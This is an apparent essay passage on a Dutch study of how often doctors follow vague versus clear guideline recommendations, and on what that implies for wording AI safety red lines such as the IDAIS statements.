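If the doctors had followed the vague recommendations as often as the clear ones, they would have followed the guidelines in about 700 more decisions, raising the overall rate of compliance from 61% to 67%. But Grol and colleagues say they can't draw conclusions about causes, so the study doesn't show that clearer wording would have had this effect. Guideline writers may be vague where the evidence is weak, and doctors may ignore those recommendations because of the weak evidence rather than the vague wording.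 It is also harder to judge whether a doctor has followed vague advice.

The study has other limits. Its assessors agreed only moderately. About 18% of the decisions involved vague recommendations, so if all 47 recommendations came up equally often, only about eight were vague, and a few unusual ones could have changed the result. Vagueness, controversy and changes of routine together explained only 17% of the variation in how often doctors followed the advice.

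Similar measurements are rare. *How can we improve guideline use?*, a review of which guideline features encourage doctors to use them, found 18 relevant studies among 1,348 search results. Only one was a randomised trial and one was observational. Most of the others collected opinions or reviewed earlier work.

Drafters often make a sentence vague to avoid controversy. In this study, doctors followed vague recommendations about as rarely as controversial ones, so a committee that replaces a clear but contested demand with a vague one may gain signatures without increasing compliance.

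The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Developing Clinical Recommendations for Clinical Practice Guidelines* has a sensible rule for deliberate vagueness. Guideline writers may be vague because they lack evidence, can't agree, fear lawsuits or have economic reasons, but they should explain why. The summary that accompanies each recommendation has an entry for "Deliberate Vagueness". The academy also discourages the word "consider", since nobody can measure whether a doctor has considered something.

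The IDAIS signatories could adopt this rule at their next meeting. When the Beijing group wrote that AI should not "substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, they could have explained whether they chose that word because they lacked a reliable test, disagreed about the threshold or wanted to keep the details secret. A regulator would want to know which, because better tests would solve the first problem but not the second.

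The Dutch percentages themselves don't apply to AI. A doctor who follows good advice about sore throats doesn't lose patients to a rival who ignores it, but an AI developer that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. A precise red line could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to its wording. Doctors also make similar decisions thousands of times, so a guideline they follow two-thirds of the time still does a lot of good, whereas a red line against AI systems that escape human control would have to hold every time.
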